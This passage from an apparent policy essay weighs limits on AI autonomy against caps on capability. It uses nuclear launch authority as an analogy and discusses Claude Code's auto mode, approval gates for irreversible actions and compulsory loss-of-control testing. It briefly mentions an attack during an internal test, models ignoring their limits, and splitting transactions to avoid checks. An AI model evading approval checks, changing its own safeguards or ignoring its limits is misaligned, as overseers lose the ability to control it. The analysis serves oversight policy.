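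The usual reason for limiting machines' autonomy, that they make too many mistakes, also weakens as they improve. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said he would choose a self-driving Waymo taxi over an average human driver every time, and he expected AI to overtake people in much intelligence and targeting work too. Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official, said this was probably right, but that using nuclear weapons is inherently a political decision. He pointed out that the United States could have let a computer carry out a nuclear war plan long ago, without AI.

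If Vaddi is right, better software does not weaken the case for a human launch decision. Many limits on AI agents, however, become harder to justify as systems improve. Amodei's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons rested on the unreliability of current systems, so by his own argument it could end when they improve. Anthropic has already cut back on permission requests because software did better than people in a test of dangerous commands. The company made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August, and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps.

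### What a limit on use leaves behind

A government that requires a human launch order still has its missiles, and a company that limits an agent's autonomy still has the model, so either could later remove the limit. Replacing missile crews with an automatic system would take time, but a Claude Code user can switch to a less restrictive mode by pressing two keys. Someone who built a Scientist AI as a passive adviser could turn it into an agent by adding a fairly simple program that carries out its answers.

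A cap on AI capability stops people from giving more autonomy to more capable models for as long as the cap holds, because those models are not built. But it also rules out their harmless uses, which helps explain the hostile response to Amodei's much milder proposal.

An autonomy limit can also weaken as each user approves a little more, whereas a company has to deliberately decide to exceed a limit on training.

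### Fencing off a few decisions

Supporters of limits on AI autonomy can learn from nuclear launch. The United States automated much of its warning system but kept a person in charge of the decision to launch. AI developers could likewise let agents take most small steps alone and require human approval only for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as releasing a new model or giving an agent permission to change its own safeguards.

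Claude Code already works somewhat like this. The reviewing model is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside server. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people can consider a few important questions carefully.

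Someone still has to choose which decisions to reserve for people. When McGuire worked for the National Security Commission on AI and the White House, he looked for military decisions to reserve besides the use of nuclear weapons. He found no clear candidates, because automation promised such large advantages that Pentagon officials were uneasy about ruling it out elsewhere. Civilian regulators may find the choice easier, since requiring a person to approve large bank transfers, for example, does not create a military disadvantage.

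A harmful result can also come from many small steps, none of which needs a person's approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations that look safe individually can combine in harmful ways. A bank could ask for approval when an agent's total payments for the day pass a limit, so that splitting one transfer into 50 would not avoid the check. Such a limit is much harder to set for access to computers or information, which have no simple total.

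### Letting capability set the limit on autonomy

Governments and companies can also combine the two kinds of limit by letting a model's capability determine how much it may do alone. Aguirre's liability rules work this way, with the computing cap as a backstop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as a model's capabilities pass set thresholds, but the policy is voluntary. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

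A law would be harder for a company to change. The Decoder reports that Amodei has called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, much as the FAA can ground an unsafe aircraft. If the tests for loss of control were good enough, they would keep a model that ignored its limits from reaching the public.

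However, a rule about public release would miss much of what happens inside an AI company. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, and the research that Claude leads at Anthropic takes place before a new model is ready to sell. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would cover part of this gap, because they would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. But they would only check and report, so the company would still decide whether to stop a training run.
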